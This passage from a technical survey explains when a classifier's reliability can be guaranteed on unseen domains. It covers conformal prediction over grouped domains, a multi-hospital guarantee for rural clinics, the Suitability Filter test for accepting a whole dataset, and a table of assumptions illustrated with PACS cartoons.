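These domains have to be separate from the training domains, whereas an engineer can test a threshold rule by holding out one training domain at a time. In PACS, training already uses every style except the unseen one, which leaves none for calibration. With SVIRO's ten car models, training on one and calibrating on the other nine would leave a 10% risk that an eleventh is the worst. The result also doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall if the new domain is the worst.

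Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas have studied conformal prediction for grouped data like this. In one simple method, the engineer draws one labelled example at random from each calibration domain and applies the unweighted formula for v(y) with n = D. The smallest possible v(y) is 1/(D + 1), which is 25% with three domains, so at ε = 5% every set contains every label and the system never answers. Excluding any label at this ε again requires at least nineteen domains.

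Exchangeability is hard to defend for picture styles, which researchers choose because they differ. It is easier to defend for cameras or hospitals, and an operator can sometimes ensure it by selecting sites at random. If a company with twenty sites chooses nineteen at random for calibration, the twentieth is exchangeable with them, but a site that opens five years later with new equipment would not be.

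### One classifier for every hospital

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider a tool trained on data from well-equipped hospitals that rural clinics will also use. They assume nothing about how the clinics resemble the hospitals. They do assume that a known class contains at least one classifier, f*, with an error rate of at most α in every hospital. The benchmark is the set of all classifiers in the class with an error rate of at most β in every hospital, where β is larger than α. Their algorithm picks a classifier f̂ that meets the following guarantee in every new domain:

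error of f̂ ≤ highest error of any benchmark classifier in that domain + ε

The guarantee is useful if the hospitals are varied enough that every classifier that passes in all of them also works in the clinics. If the hospitals are all alike, some benchmark classifier may fail completely in a clinic, and f̂ can then fail too without violating the guarantee. The result also holds in world B, but it guarantees almost nothing there.

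Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labelled patients required across k hospitals is

[β / (β − α)²] · k · (d + log(1/δ))

where d is the VC dimension and δ the probability of failure. Dwork and colleagues also study a looser benchmark that lets a classifier fail in a share γ of the hospitals, which replaces k with 1/γ. With α = 5%, β = 10%, d = 100 and 200 hospitals, the main term falls from 800,000 patients to 80,000 if a classifier may fail in ten of them. The looser benchmark contains more classifiers, so its worst member may do worse in a clinic.

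In the worst case, a labelled sample from the clinic barely reduces the number of hospital patients needed until the sample is almost large enough to train a classifier on its own.

The classifiers in *Rural Readiness* label every input, but an engineer could turn the benchmark into a competence region by accepting only inputs on which all its members agree. Since f* is a member, an accepted label can be wrong only where f* is wrong, so the region is safe in any domain where f* works. But a class as flexible as a neural network contains rules that fit all the hospitals and disagree about almost any unfamiliar input, so the region could be nearly empty. Checking whether a few trained networks agree is not an adequate substitute, because the networks in Rocha and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed even where they were badly wrong.

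### Accepting or rejecting the whole domain

Some users need to know only whether a classifier is good enough for their data as a whole. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) test this from unlabelled inputs. They fit a logistic regression on labelled data from the training domains to estimate the probability that each predicted label is correct. The regression combines twelve signals computed from the logits, including the maximum softmax probability, energy and margin. They then average these estimates separately over the user's data and over a test set from the training domains.

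A statistical test then compares the two averages. The classifier counts as suitable only if the estimates are strong evidence against the hypothesis that accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a margin m. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". If the estimated probabilities are correct on average in both domains, the test wrongly accepts a classifier as suitable in at most 5% of cases at the usual setting.

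If the estimates are biased, the margin needs a correction:

corrected margin = m + overestimate in the training domains − overestimate in the new domain

Suppose the margin m is 3 percentage points, and the regression overestimates accuracy by 1 point in the training domains and 6 points in the new one. Subtracting the 5-point difference gives a corrected margin of −2, so estimated accuracy must be at least 2 points higher on the user's data than on the test set. Calculating this correction requires labels from the new domain. Pouget and colleagues state that without knowledge of the bias there is no guarantee on false positives. More unlabelled data doesn't help, because it reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

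The experiments used no correction, so they show how the method performs without a guarantee. In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with a margin of zero, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the user's data, the filter approved the classifier over 80% of the time. An engineer could run the same test on accepted inputs alone to check for a drop inside a competence region, but the estimates would have to be unbiased for those inputs.

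Klivans and colleagues prove that rejecting a whole data set is computationally about as hard as rejecting single inputs when the algorithm has to work for all distributions. If an algorithm can reject m inputs from the new domain as a group while accepting m training inputs, replacing the inputs one at a time shows that it can also distinguish a single new input from a training input slightly better than chance. Combining many such weak detectors divides the inputs into regions. The system declines to answer in regions that contain almost only new inputs, and elsewhere it can answer with few errors overall. Efficient whole-domain guarantees therefore face the same obstacles as PQ learning. The Suitability Filter avoids these obstacles by assuming that its probability estimates are accurate.

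### Before the first cartoon arrives

Without data from the new domain, the engineer can't use Rejectron, its efficient versions or the Suitability Filter, and can use weighted conformal prediction only if the density ratio is known some other way. The four results in the table don't need such data, but their assumptions are demanding, as PACS shows.

| Result | What the engineer must assume | With cartoons as the unseen domain |
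|---|---|---|
| Limit on the density ratio | no input is more than M times as common as in training | fails, because cartoons are absent from training |
| Linear rule with requested labels | one exact linear rule gives every correct label | no reason to expect such a rule for pixels or learned features |
| Exchangeable domains | the new domain comes from the same pool as the calibration domains | no styles are left for calibration, and three more would still leave a 25% risk |
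| *Rural Readiness* | some classifier in the class works in every training domain | the guarantee holds, but its error limit is unknown and may be close to 100% |
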